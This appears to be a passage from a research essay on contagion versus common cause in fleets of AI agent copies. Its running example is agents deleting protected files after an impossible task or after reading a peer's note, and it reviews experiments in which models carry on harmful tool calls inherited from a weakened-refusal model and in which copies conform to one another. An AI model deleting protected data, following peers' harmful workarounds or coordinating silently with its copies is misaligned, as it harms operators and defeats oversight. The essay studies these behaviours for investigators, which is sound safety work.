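In a mixed fleet, the weights vary again, so the warning about homophily applies in full. Suppose that 100 pairs of agents run model A, which deletes files in 40% of tasks, and 100 pairs run model B, which does so in 5%. The second agent in each pair reads the first agent's log but ignores it. Across the fleet, second agents delete files about 36% of the time when their partner has done so, and about 19% of the time when it hasn't. Within either model, the partner's behaviour makes no difference. The fleet-wide gap, which looks like contagion, arises because 89% of the first agents that delete files run model A, against 39% of those that don't. Clark's bounds allow for this kind of shift in the make-up of connected pairs.

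An operator has an advantage over a sociologist here, because the trait needn't stay hidden. Deployment records should show which model each agent ran, so the investigator can compare agents that ran the same model.

Staged version changes make this harder. Suppose an operator moves its servers one at a time to a new version that deletes files more readily. Deletions then appear on one server after another, as though something were spreading between them, even if every copy acts alone. Clark's bounds hold only if the hidden trait stays fixed, so they don't cover unmeasured version changes. The investigator needs to know the exact version each agent was running at the time, not just a product name that stays the same through an update.

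Operators also assign different models to different tasks. If the strongest model gets the hardest tasks and then deletes the most files, the extra deletions might come from its weights or from the tasks. The weights then confound the apparent effect of the trigger, even if no agent can read another's output.

Contagion can also make one model look worse than another. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who tended to have ties with others of their own type and who copied their neighbours' choices. The choices were random at first, and a person's type never affected them, yet after some time type predicted choice. In one run, the association reversed as the copying went on. Something similar could happen in a fleet where copies of model A and copies of model B keep separate logs. One copy of A might delete something by chance, and other copies of A might read the log entry and do the same,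 while B's agents never saw it. The totals alone would make A look more dangerous, although B's agents might have followed the same entry just as readily.

### True and apparent contagion

Counting deletions team by team does not avoid these problems. Contagion should leave many teams with none and a few with a great many, but teams that differ in how prone they are to delete files can produce the same counts.

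Suppose many large teams of agents average two deletions each in an afternoon. If the agents act independently and all the teams are equally prone to deletions, the number of deletions per team, n, follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events. Now suppose the teams' rates differ, following an exponential distribution with the same average of 2, and that no agent influences another. Averaging the Poisson formula over those rates gives P(n) = (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ, which is an example of apparent contagion.

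For true contagion, suppose instead that every team starts with the same rate, about 1.1 deletions per afternoon, and that each deletion adds another 1.1 to the team's rate because other agents read about it. The number of deletions per team by the end of the afternoon again follows P(n) = (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ.

| Deletions in a team | Equal rates, no influence | Unequal rates, no influence | Equal starting rates, influence |
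|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 27% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 or 4 | 27% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 13% | 13% |

The times of the deletions would help in this case. With contagion, deletions come on average three times as fast at the end of the afternoon as at the start, whereas unequal teams delete at a steady average rate. But if the influence of each deletion fades in the right way over the afternoon, contagion can reproduce the timing of the unequal teams as well.

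Identical weights help by removing one source of unequal proneness. Suppose all the teams run one model on the same task, and a third of them have no deletions while 13% have five or more. Independent deletions at equal rates would explain this pattern poorly. Contagion could explain it, but so could any condition that varied between teams, such as different files or deadlines. The advantage is also lost in comparisons between fleets that run different models, or of one fleet before and after an update, because proneness may then differ again.

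### Identical twins

Identical twins are the nearest human counterpart to copies of a model, since they have nearly the same genes but separate experiences. Comparing a twin who smokes with a co-twin who doesn't holds their genes constant, much as comparing two copies holds the weights constant. But twins also influence each other, and we can't tell how much from their similarity alone.

Geneticists use sibling-interaction models to separate the two. Each twin's behaviour, x, consists of the twin's own tendency, z, plus some fraction b of the other twin's behaviour:

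x₁ = z₁ + b·x₂ and x₂ = z₂ + b·x₁

Let r be the correlation between the twins' own tendencies. It should be higher for identical twins than for fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Solving the two equations shows that the variance of x is proportional to 1 + b² + 2br. Without influence, b is zero and behaviour varies equally widely among both kinds of twins. If b is positive, twins amplify each other's tendencies, especially when those tendencies are alike, so behaviour varies more among identical twins. With b = 0.2, and r = 0.8 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, the variance is 13% higher among identical twins.

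A higher correlation between identical twins wouldn't be enough to show influence, because their genes could account for it. The difference in variance is more informative, but only if identical and fraternal twins have equally varied tendencies to begin with and influence each other equally strongly. Equal influence is doubtful, since people may take more notice of an identical twin, which for copies would be a match effect.

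The method also requires pairs that differ in relatedness, but every pair in a one-model fleet consists of identical copies. To make a similar comparison, an operator would have to pair some copies with a different model, on the same tasks and with the same channel between them.

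## Putting the question so that it has an answer

Pairing some copies with a different model could show how strongly copies influence one another, but it wouldn't tell an investigator whether to tick "contagion" or "common cause" on an incident form that offers only those two boxes. In the mixed version of the afternoon, nine agents deleted protected files after receiving an impossible task and reading another agent's note. The form's question has no answer in such cases because neither box describes them, but narrower questions about the task, the note and the weights can be answered.

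### Causes that work only together

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The house could have caught fire without it, if someone had knocked over an oil stove. The short-circuit was also not enough by itself, because the fire needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Together these conditions were enough, but the others would not have been enough without the short-circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an inus condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. According to *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007), Mackie's 1974 version replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant", which allows that something else could have filled the same role.

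The note fits this description for a typical follower. It led to a deletion only in combination with the impossible task, susceptible weights, permission to delete and the random draw, and with a different draw the agent might have deleted its files without the note. The draw belongs on the list because Mackie assumes that some full set of conditions guarantees the result, and an agent with the same task and note deletes files only half the time. The task and the weights can fit the description just as well as the note, and Mackie accepts that a result may have no unique cause.

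Geneticists have had a similar argument about nature and nurture. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, traced it to a confusion between two problems. One is finding out which of two mutually exclusive causes produced a result, as when a doctor needs to know whether a disorder comes from a rare pair of defective genes or from many ordinary genes acting with the environment. The other is analysing causes that interact to produce one result, as genes and environment do in everyone. If two men lay bricks for a wall, Lewontin writes, we can credit each with the bricks he laid. But when one man only prepares the mortar and his partner sets the bricks in it, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to decide who contributed more. A follower's deletion is like the second wall, so there is no natural way to assign one percentage of it to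 the task and the rest to the note.

Lewontin also explains why analysing the differences between individuals doesn't solve this problem. If everyone in a population carries the same version of an important gene, that gene accounts for none of the differences between them, however much it matters to each. Likewise, in a fleet that runs a single model, such an analysis would attribute none of the differences to the weights.

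Some philosophers think that causes can be compared. Demirtas (2022) defends this idea in *Causation comes in degrees*, using questions such as which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. But two factories are like two bricklayers, because each adds its own waste. Even if the task was more of a cause than the note, ranking them doesn't give percentages that add up to 100.

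The form's question works for some deletions. An investigator can rule out contagion for the three agents that had read nothing from any other agent. The question fails only for agents that had both the task and the note.

### Three comparisons

Y(w, t, m) is 1 if an instance with weights w commits the act when given trigger t and messages m from its peers, and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call the values of Y for different inputs potential outcomes, because only one of them happens. Susceptibility, s(t, m), is the average of Y(w, t, m) over the random draws, with w fixed at the weights of the model in use.

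A follower in the susceptible fleet of 1,000 had a 0.40 chance of acting if it received the faulty task and read a message from a copy that had acted. In the table, 0 means no trigger or no message, and w′ means the weights of a safe model.

| Would the instance have acted … | Compare Y(w, t, m) with | Chance of acting after the change |
|---|---|---|
| without its peers' outputs? | Y(w, t, 0) | 0.02 |
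| without the trigger? | Y(w, 0, m) | 0.05 |
| with other weights? | Y(w′, t, m) | 0 |

Each comparison has an answer, and more than one row can show a large effect. Here, any one of the three changes would have prevented most acts of this kind.

Rerunning a follower without the message can't show for certain what it would have done, because removing the message changes the probabilities behind every later token, so the rerun can't repeat the original run's luck exactly. But the two rates limit the chance that the follower would have acted anyway. Of every 100 instances in its position, about 40 act with the message and 2 without it, so at most 2 of those 40, or 5%, would have acted without the message.

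The relevant comparison depends on what the investigator wants to explain. Mackie uses the term "causal field" for the range of cases within which a cause has to make a difference. Someone who asks why a man developed skin cancer may want to know why he has it now and didn't before, and a dose of radiation could be the answer. But the radiation can't explain why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not.

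The weights are like the radiation. They can't explain differences within a fleet that runs one model, but they may explain why one company's agents deleted files when another company's agents refused the same task. On Mackie's account, a feature can be part of the field or a possible cause, but not both at once. If investigators treat the weights as part of the field when they explain the note, and then name them as a cause a page later in the incident report, they have changed the question.

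### When influence counts as contagion

Removing all the messages from a context shows whether peers' outputs mattered, but not whether one act led to another, which is a narrower claim. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (Ogburn and VanderWeele, 2014) separates these claims. It uses "interference" for cases where one person's treatment may affect another's outcome. Interference is by contagion if the effect runs through the first person's own outcome, and direct if it doesn't.

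Their example is a household in which one of two people receives cooking classes, nutritional advice and coupons for fresh produce. Both eat better as a result, and the untreated person's cholesterol falls. If the outcome of interest is cholesterol, the interference is direct, because one person's cholesterol does not affect the other's. If the outcome is diet, the same events are contagion, because one person's healthier diet led to the other's.

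Agents raise the same problem, because whether contagion occurred depends on which act the investigator counts as the outcome. Suppose agent 1 works out that it can meet the size limit only by deleting protected files, writes this in the log and stops. Agent 7 reads the entry and deletes its own protected files. If the outcome is deleting a protected file, agent 1 influenced agent 7 but there was no contagion, because agent 1 never deleted anything. If the outcome is proposing or carrying out a deletion, there was contagion, because agent 1's log entry counts as a proposal.

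In symbols, let M₇(1) be the messages that reach agent 7 if agent 1 commits the act, and M₇(0) the messages that reach it if agent 1 doesn't. Contagion from agent 1 to agent 7 means that

Y₇(w, t, M₇(1)) = 1 and Y₇(w, t, M₇(0)) = 0.

The narrow definition is useful in practice because it separates what a lock on file deletion would prevent from what it wouldn't. Stopping agent 1 from deleting files would break a chain of contagion, but agent 1 could still write a log entry without deleting anything. The definition also fits the reproduction number, which counts only the followers of instances that acted.

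An operator can protect agent 7 without changing what agent 1 does to its own files. Ogburn and VanderWeele describe a flu vaccine that prevents some infections and makes others harder to pass on, and they call the second benefit an infectiousness effect. An instruction not to post workarounds in the log would have the same kind of effect. Agent 1 might still delete its files, but agent 7 would not learn about it.

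The order of events has to be clear too. Two outcomes recorded at the same moment can't cause each other, so Ogburn and VanderWeele draw each person's outcome at a series of times, with steps short enough that smaller differences in timing wouldn't affect transmission. For agents, the steps should probably be single messages and tool calls, since totals at the end of the afternoon are far too coarse.

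### One copy or the whole fleet

"Would it have acted with other weights?" has no answer until the investigator specifies the other weights. Suppose the present model deletes files in 30% of impossible tasks, with or without a note, and a proposed replacement does so in 2% without a note and 60% with one. The replacement would reduce deletions if fewer than about half of the agents read notes, and increase them if more did. Lewontin makes the same point with two genotypes, each of which does better than the other in some environments, so neither is better in general.

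The investigator must also decide how many copies get the new weights. Suppose the new model never deletes files on its own initiative but always follows a note telling it to. If only agent 7 runs it, the note is still in the log and agent 7 deletes its files. If all forty agents run it, no agent writes the note, so no files are deleted. An investigator who tested one copy would correctly conclude that the new weights make no difference to whether agent 7 deletes its files, while one who tested the whole fleet would correctly conclude that they prevent every deletion.

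Ogburn and VanderWeele name three such comparisons. A unit-level effect is the effect of changing one individual's treatment while everyone else's stays fixed. A spillover effect is the effect of changing the others' treatment while the individual's stays fixed. An overall effect compares two policies for the whole group.

The results for single copies can't be added up to get the result for the whole fleet. The susceptible fleet of 1,000 copies averages 100 acts by the branching calculation. Giving one copy safe weights prevents about 0.5 acts on average, of which 0.1 is its own and 0.4 are acts by copies that would have followed it, directly or through others. Multiplying by 1,000 suggests that giving every copy safe weights would prevent 500 acts, five times as many as take place. The total is too high because it counts an act at the end of a long chain once for every earlier copy that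 could have broken the chain.

The trigger raises the same issue. If one follower gets an ordinary task but still reads the message, its chance of acting falls from 0.40 to 0.05. If the whole fleet gets ordinary tasks, very few members start, few messages appear, and the average chance of acting falls to about 0.001. An investigator reporting the trigger's effect therefore has to say whether the messages stayed the same or changed with the task.

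Messages can also substitute for one another. Mackie mentions a man whom a firing squad shoots through the heart with two bullets at once. Neither bullet was necessary for his death, but he would have lived if neither had hit him. Similarly, if an agent has read two notes and either would have persuaded it, removing one note at a time would suggest that neither mattered. It is safer to remove all the peers' outputs first and then test them separately.

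### Acts that would have come anyway

A note may only make an already likely deletion happen sooner. Suppose an agent with an impossible task keeps trying until it deletes the files or runs out of time. During each hour, it has a 10% chance of deleting them without the note and a 50% chance with it.

| Hours allowed | Has deleted, without the note | Has deleted, with the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
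| 1 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | 56 points |
| 8 | 57% | almost 100% | 43 points |
| 24 | 92% | almost 100% | 8 points |

The note's effect could be 56 points or 8, depending on when the investigator stops counting, so a claim about contagion needs a time limit. The operator's circumstances should determine that limit. If a person checks the fleet every two hours and would have withdrawn the impossible task, the two-hour figure is the relevant one, because the later deletions would not have happened.

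Every agent that reads the log also needs to be followed for the same length of time afterward. In Ogburn and VanderWeele's flu studies, a person who falls ill on the last day of the season has almost no time to infect anyone before record-keeping stops. They suggest following each household for a fixed number of days after its first case. Similarly, an agent that opened the log five minutes before the end of the afternoon provides little evidence about the note.

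Even with a time limit, a message can cause an act that would have happened without it. Mackie describes a man who has a heart attack at 4:50 and dies at 5:00. The man was already in a condition that would have brought on a stroke at 4:55 and also killed him at 5:00. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, Mackie counts the heart attack as the cause of death. Similarly, a session record might show agent 7 following the note step by step, while reruns show that it would almost certainly have deleted the files by evening without the note. The note caused the deletion, but closing the log would not have saved the files. An investigator with both findings should report both, because the record describes what happened and the reruns indicate what a remedy would achieve.

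### One instance or the cluster

Suppose the scheduling script passes a task to another agent whenever one gives up. Without the note, agent 7 would have given up, and the script would have handed the task to agent 12, which might have deleted the same files. Mackie discusses a similar case, in which Smith and Jones commit a crime that the head of their organisation would otherwise have sent others to commit. He still counts their actions as the cause of the crime. The note may have made no difference to whether the files were deleted, even though agent 7 would not have acted without it.

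Questions about a whole cluster also need to specify its size. In the mixed afternoon, twelve of forty agents deleted files. Without the note, each would have had about a one-in-ten chance of doing so, so on average four would have deleted files. The chance of five or more doing so would have been 37%, but the chance of twelve or more would have been less than one in a thousand. The claim that there would have been a cluster anyway is therefore quite plausible if a cluster means at least five deletions, but almost certainly false if it means at least twelve.

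### If all the copies are one agent

So far each session has counted as a separate agent, but there are other ways to count. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share one root system. Each trunk is in one sense an individual, because cutting it down leaves the others standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest single organism on Earth. The essay argues that the question of what the individual is in Pando has no obvious unique answer, and that AI systems are at least as strange.

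Chalmers gives a more definite answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. By that standard, forty sessions with separate memories are forty entities, although a log that all of them read might make the count less clear. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the interesting problems. That may not matter to someone investigating file deletions, because experiments can change the mechanics.

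The comparison between Y(w, t, m) and Y(w, t, 0) doesn't depend on who wrote m, so it is the same whether we count the forty sessions as forty agents or as one. If they are one agent, the log entry is a note that the agent wrote to itself, and "contagion" seems the wrong word. Rerunning agent 7's session with and without the note still gives the same two rates, and if those rates differ, closing the log would have prevented deletions.

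The comparison does need a boundary between a session's own text and text from outside. The context provides one, since the note was not in agent 7's context until agent 7 opened the log. If a main session hands work to helpers and reads back their summaries, the system has more such boundaries, and the investigator should say which ones count.

How we count agents still matters for other purposes. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, argues that the law must identify which AI did the harm before it can hold anyone accountable, and notes that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. Whether twelve deletions are the misconduct of twelve agents or of one could affect who pays. A copy's own view of whether it is the same agent as the others could also affect the deletions themselves, if it trusts a note more when it believes it wrote the note.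 The investigator can then vary that belief like any other part of the context.

### Copies that predict each other

Copies might also act together without exchanging messages. Suppose the forty agents share one folder, which will fall below the size limit only if at least ten of them delete files. An agent that believes it is alone has no reason to delete its files, because that wouldn't be enough. But an agent that knows of its copies and expects them to reason as it does may delete its files.

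*The Pando Problem* describes how such coordination could arise. One route is evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an option by what choosing it would indicate about the world as well as by what it would cause. If similar systems tend to choose alike, an agent that predicts what the others will do has a reason to do the same. The essay aims to improve intuitions and reports no experiment showing that agents do this, so it describes a possible cause of clusters that should be checked for but is not yet established.

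In the causal graph this is a common cause, although it looks like influence between agents. The weights and the task produce agent 7's expectation about the others, and that expectation leads to agent 7's deletion. No arrow runs from agent 1's actual deletion to agent 7's. If the operator secretly blocked agent 1, agent 7 would act as before. It would also act as before if the operator secretly gave the other thirty-nine agents different weights, because it would still expect them to behave like copies of itself.

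Comparing Y(w, t, m) with Y(w, t, 0) would therefore show no effect, and closing the log would prevent nothing. The investigator can detect this kind of coordination by varying the information about other copies in the task description. Keeping the messages empty throughout, the investigator runs the task many times with a statement that thirty-nine copies are working on it, and many times with a statement that the agent is working alone. A large difference between the two sets of runs would mean that expectations about copies matter. If agent 7 had learned about its copies from another agent's note, that information would belong under m, and the ordinary comparison would detect its effect.

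### Wording the finding

An investigator can replace the tick-box with a short statement that names the act, the period, the model version and the changes considered. For the mixed afternoon, the statement might read as follows:

> Between noon and 6 p.m., twelve of forty agents running the same version of one model each deleted a protected file. All forty had a task that they could not complete by permitted means. Three of the twelve had read nothing from another agent. The other nine were among eighteen agents that read a note by an agent that had already deleted files. We estimate that about two of the eighteen would have deleted files by 6 p.m. if they had had the same task and model but had not read the note. If all forty agents had received feasible tasks, we would expect almost no deletions, because probably no agent would have written the note. We have not tested how agents respond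 to the note on a feasible task, whether they behave differently when told that they are working alone, or what would have happened if one agent, or all forty, had run a different model.

If the form has room for only one sentence, the investigator can write that an impossible task led three agents to delete protected files, and that most of the other nine deletions would probably not have happened without a note that one of the three wrote.

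## Measuring how readily copies respond to a trigger and to each other

An investigator can fill several of the gaps in that finding by rerunning the model under controlled conditions. For the file deletions, the investigator needs to measure six rates, each the share of runs in which an agent deletes protected files within a fixed time. In the table, model A is the one the company runs and model B is any other model.

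| Rate | Agent's model | Task | Note in the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | A | feasible | none |
| Triggered | A | impossible | none |
| A reads A | A | impossible | by a copy of A |
| A reads B | A | impossible | by B |
| B reads A | B | impossible | by A |
| B reads B | B | impossible | by a copy of B |

The gap between "unprompted" and "triggered" measures the effect of the task, and the gap between "triggered" and "A reads A" measures the effect of a copy's note. Comparing "A reads A" with "A reads B" tests for a match effect, but the result can mislead, so the last two rates are used to correct it. None of the experiments described below measures all six rates for one harmful act, so the evidence comes from several of them.

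### How often agents start the act

Wu and colleagues built a test, RogueHandoff-20, with 20 office and technical scenarios, such as a customer refund, a software release and the handling of medical data. In each scenario, an agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, one that commits a particular violation, and one that completes the task properly. The test counts harm only if a protected record shows that the agent used the harmful tool on the right target. Talking about the violation, or trying it and failing, doesn't count.

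On normal tasks, three of the four models in the main comparison did no harm in 20 runs, and the fourth did harm once. Twenty runs are too few to show that a model almost never does harm. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still 5% when p is 13.9%. Wu and colleagues point out that 0 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 14%, by the usual 5% threshold.

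In a fleet of forty agents doing ordinary work, a rate of 14% would cause five or six deletions every afternoon. The deletion example assumed a rate of one in a thousand. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below that, an operator would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion.

The normal tasks also don't show how agents respond to an impossible task, because each scenario includes a tool that completes the work properly. Disabling that tool would make the scenarios much more like the faulty task in the deletion example and would give the "triggered" rate, but the experiment had no such condition.

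### How often agents carry on with it

Wu and colleagues gave each model an unfinished session from a version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals. That version had received a harmful request, inspected the scenario and proposed the harmful tool call, and the researchers froze the session before the call ran. Because the inherited history contains the harmful request, they used the same request on its own as the comparison.

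| Model tested | Harm on normal task | Harm after direct request | Harm after inheriting the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The last column alone would exaggerate the influence of the inherited work, because some models would have done much of the harm if asked directly. The increase is still large for DeepSeek. Nine scenarios ended in harm only when it inherited the work, and no scenario ended in harm only when it was asked directly. If the two conditions were equally dangerous, a split this lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time. The other percentages are less precise than they look. The 40% for GLM-5.3 Flash is 8 of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 64%.

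If we treat the harmful request as a trigger, the three columns correspond to an unprompted rate, a triggered rate, and a triggered rate with another agent's output added. The models rank in the same order in the last two columns. Wu and colleagues tested two further models with the unfinished call written out as text, because some providers rejected the original format. These two nearly fit the same order. A second DeepSeek service went from 60% to 100%, and a model that a third party offered as GPT-5.5 went from 21% to 53%.

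This is the pattern to expect if the same weights govern both responses, so that a model prone to act on a trigger is also prone to follow another agent. But the support is weaker than it first appears because both conditions contain the same harmful request. A model that readily obeys such requests would score high in both even if the inherited work had no influence on it. Using an impossible task and a separately written note would be a harder test.

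The results depended heavily on what the inherited work contained. In a follow-up with two of the models, the researchers cut the history off after about a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the cut came just after a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it interrupted reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek did no harm in its 60 runs with a shortened history, but it didn't complete any of the tasks safely either. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

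The runs cut after a tool call weren't chosen at random, so something else about those scenarios may explain the difference. Still, the difference suggests that a log entry with the exact deletion command may be more dangerous than a longer entry that only describes the idea. An investigator who wants to know why agents followed a note should test the note as written, because a summary may have a very different effect.

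### How many messages, and under what instructions

The fleet calculation earlier assumed that each message gives its reader a separate 0.40 chance of acting, but real agents may respond to messages in combination. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small model that some number of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

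The model's probability of adopting a claim followed an S-shaped curve as more peers accepted it, staying low at first, climbing steeply around a threshold, and then levelling off. The model had an even chance of adopting a plausible claim when three peers whom the prompt described as experts had accepted it. With unreliable peers, it took more than nine.

If agents respond to notes about file deletion only after seeing more than one, a test with a single note can badly underestimate contagion. Suppose agents ignore one note but follow two notes 80% of the time. An investigator who tests one note will find no effect and conclude that the log is harmless, even though a second note would trigger most of the agents that read it. A safer test starts with as many notes as agents saw in the incident, then uses fewer to find where the response begins.

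The instructions mattered even more than the number of peers. With the same weights throughout, an agent described in its prompt as credulous adopted both plausible and implausible claims after a single endorsement, while one described as hardened or skeptical never adopted them, even when all ten peers had. Copies of one model are therefore equally susceptible only in that they would respond alike to the same context. If a company gives forty copies different standing instructions, their levels of risk may differ considerably. Conversely, a badly worded instruction file that goes to every agent is itself a common cause of failure.

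Banerjee and Moghaddas also let 30 simulated agents influence one another. Beliefs spread further when an agent's contacts were also in contact with each other, reaching 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% in more random networks. In another simulation, a few agents held the belief permanently and brought the rest into agreement. Once everyone agreed, the belief survived even after the researchers removed all the permanent believers. If harmful workarounds behave like this, deleting the original note might not stop agents that keep seeing others use the workaround. It would therefore be worth measuring how readily agents give up a workaround as well as how readily they adopt it.

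These results show what kind of response to look for, but the numbers don't transfer to file deletion. The two models in the study had about 3 and 7 billion parameters, accepting a forecast has no consequences for an agent, and the "peers" were only a count in the prompt. Since no peer wrote anything, the study can't show whether a copy's writing is especially persuasive to other copies.

### Agents that fail alike without contact

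*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion between models, but began by running each model alone. Those runs provide some data on how often copies will do the same thing when none has read another's output. Seven open models were given three tasks with two possible answers each: judging whether a statement is positive or negative, answering a common-sense question, and deciding whether a remark is sarcastic. Each model answered every item ten times.

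Copies usually agreed. On the sentiment task, six of the seven models gave the same answer all ten times on more than 90% of the items. Shared weights didn't guarantee agreement, though, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B gave both answers at least once on 58% of the sarcasm items, so ten copies working on one of those items would often have disagreed.

Models with different weights also made the same mistakes. Google's Gemma 4B gave the "positive" answer to the sarcasm question all ten times on 95.9% of the items, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B did so on 98.2%, so both did so on at least 94%. That answer was correct for at most 54% of the items. The two models therefore gave the same wrong answer all ten times on at least 40% of the items, without any contact between them.

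Laustsen and colleagues suggest that sarcasm is so hard to detect in a short text that most models fall back on a bias towards one answer. Whatever the reason, models with different weights can still have a common-cause failure. An operator who ran Gemma 4B and Qwen 7B side by side so that each could catch the other's errors would gain very little on this task. GPT-OSS 20B would have been a more useful second opinion in one respect, since it didn't share their strong preference for one answer.

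A model that answers consistently when alone may still be easy to persuade. Gemma 27B gave the same answer all ten times on about 98% of the sarcasm items, yet it was the most easily influenced of the four larger models. Across those four models and three tasks, the more consistent models tended to be more susceptible, with a rank correlation of 0.61. So even after a thousand identical, well-behaved solo runs, an operator can't conclude that the copies would resist a bad note.

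Copies certainly share one susceptibility, but it is not known whether that susceptibility is high for both triggers and messages. For harmful requests and unfinished harmful work, Wu and colleagues' results support high susceptibility to both in every model they tested, although the support is weak for Qwen's response to the inherited work. There is much less evidence about the conditions in the deletion example, which are impossible tasks and notes that agents write unprompted.

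### Whether copies follow each other more than strangers

Qwen3.8-27B's results in RogueHandoff-20 are not evidence of a match effect, even though the harmful work it inherited had been written by Qwen. It continued that work in 95% of scenarios, the highest rate among the four models in the main comparison. But it also did harm in 90% of scenarios when it received the request directly, perhaps because the version under test came from the same provider service as the one with weakened refusals. Inheriting the work turned two scenarios from harmless to harmful and one from harmful to harmless, which is too small a difference to be evidence of any effect.

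Qwen had little room to get worse, so a comparison in percentage points is somewhat biased against finding a match effect. Comparing odds, the ratio of harmful runs to harmless ones, reduces this problem. Qwen's odds roughly doubled when it inherited the work, from 9 to 19, while those of the other three models rose by a factor of between five and nine, so if anything the copy responded least. But Qwen had only two harmless runs to begin with, which makes its figure too unstable to show that copies respond less. Qwen also wrote all the histories, so nobody can tell how it would have responded to another model's.

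Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied which model the senders ran. A central agent decided whether a news claim was true after reading reports from two groups of agents, one running the same model as the central agent and the other running a different one. Its decision matched the same-model group's reports 80–88% of the time and the other group's 69–78% of the time. The same-model match was higher in every set-up, by 7 to 13 percentage points.

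Han and colleagues suggest that the central agent is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. But the solo runs of Gemma and Qwen show that two copies would tend to agree even if neither read the other's output. Also, a formula computed the central decision, and it gave the central agent's own answer three times the weight of any single report made with equal confidence. To detect influence, the researchers would need to know the central agent's answer before it read the reports, then check whether reports from copies changed that answer more often than reports from different models did.

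Differences of 7 to 13 points are also weak evidence because something unexplained can move the results by 18 points. In one arrangement, the outer agents judged each claim before seeing any other agent's answer, so the weight that the central agent gave to its own view shouldn't have affected their accuracy. Yet with Llama 3.3, their reported accuracy rose from 62% to 80% as that weight went from 0 to 0.75.

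*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) reports evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It measures how strongly one agent's preferences shift another's. An agent produces two answers using different reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence. A second agent picks the better answer, and a fixed rule makes the first agent more likely to use the winning strategy again. The strength of the influence is the relative change in the first agent's mix of strategies after 20 rounds.

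When all three agents ran DeepSeek, the average influence from one agent to another was between 0.14 and 0.30. Liu describes this as three to five times weaker than the influence between different models, but that comparison uses figures of 0.85 to 1.3 from an earlier paper. When Liu ran the new experiment with GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude agents, the influence between them was only 0.12 to 0.19, if anything weaker than between copies.

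The method can't settle which is stronger, because it registers a similar amount of influence when there is none. When Liu replaced the second agent's choices with coin flips, the average influence was 0.13 in one analysis and 0.17 in another, compared with 0.20 and 0.15 with real agents. Neither difference was statistically significant. The main results also come from at most four repetitions. Even with less noise, the experiment would measure how a fixed rule responds to another agent's verdicts, rather than how an agent reads a note and decides whether to act on it.

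### What the persuasion scores show

The second half of Laustsen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the comparison needed here. Each model saw its own earlier answer and explanation alongside a peer's opposite answer and explanation, and then answered again. The peer was either a copy of the model or a different model. An influence score of 0 means the peer made no difference, and 1 means the model always switched to the peer's answer.

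Scores depended more on the receiver than on the sender, with standard deviations of 0.19 between receivers' averages and 0.10 between senders'. Gemma 27B averaged between 0.78 and 0.89 depending on the task, while GPT-OSS 20B averaged only 0.28 on sarcasm. Some messages had the opposite of their intended effect. Qwen 72B often favored its own answer more strongly after receiving an objection from Llama 70B, so an investigator may find a note that makes some agents less likely to act.

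Receivers were sensitive to what else was in their context. When the prompt left out Qwen 72B's own earlier answer, Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.76, whereas Qwen's influence on Llama didn't change. Similarly, an agent that has already decided against deleting files may respond to a note very differently from one that opens the log before starting work. The test runs should begin from the point where the agent in the incident read the note.

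GPT-OSS 20B was 17–79% less susceptible to other models than to its own copies, depending on the task, which looks like a match effect. Llama 70B was 13–27% more susceptible to other models than to its own copies, which looks like the reverse.

These percentages cover different sets of items, though. Two copies can disagree about an item only if the model's answer to it varies. Two different models can also disagree about items on which each is consistent, and the averages for mixed pairs include many of those. A fairer comparison uses only the items on which both the sender and the receiver had given both answers. The published scores for those items give the following averages, where "others" means the other three of the four larger models.

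| Receiver | Sarcasm: copy / others | Common sense: copy / others | Sentiment: copy / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.85 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.51 |

On average, copies scored 0.10 higher than strangers on sarcasm, 0.02 lower on common sense and 0.05 lower on sentiment. Each of the four models sends once to itself and once to each of the others, so one easily persuaded receiver or one persuasive sender doesn't tilt these averages towards copies or strangers. The advantage for copies on sarcasm disappears when pairs involving GPT-OSS 20B are excluded.

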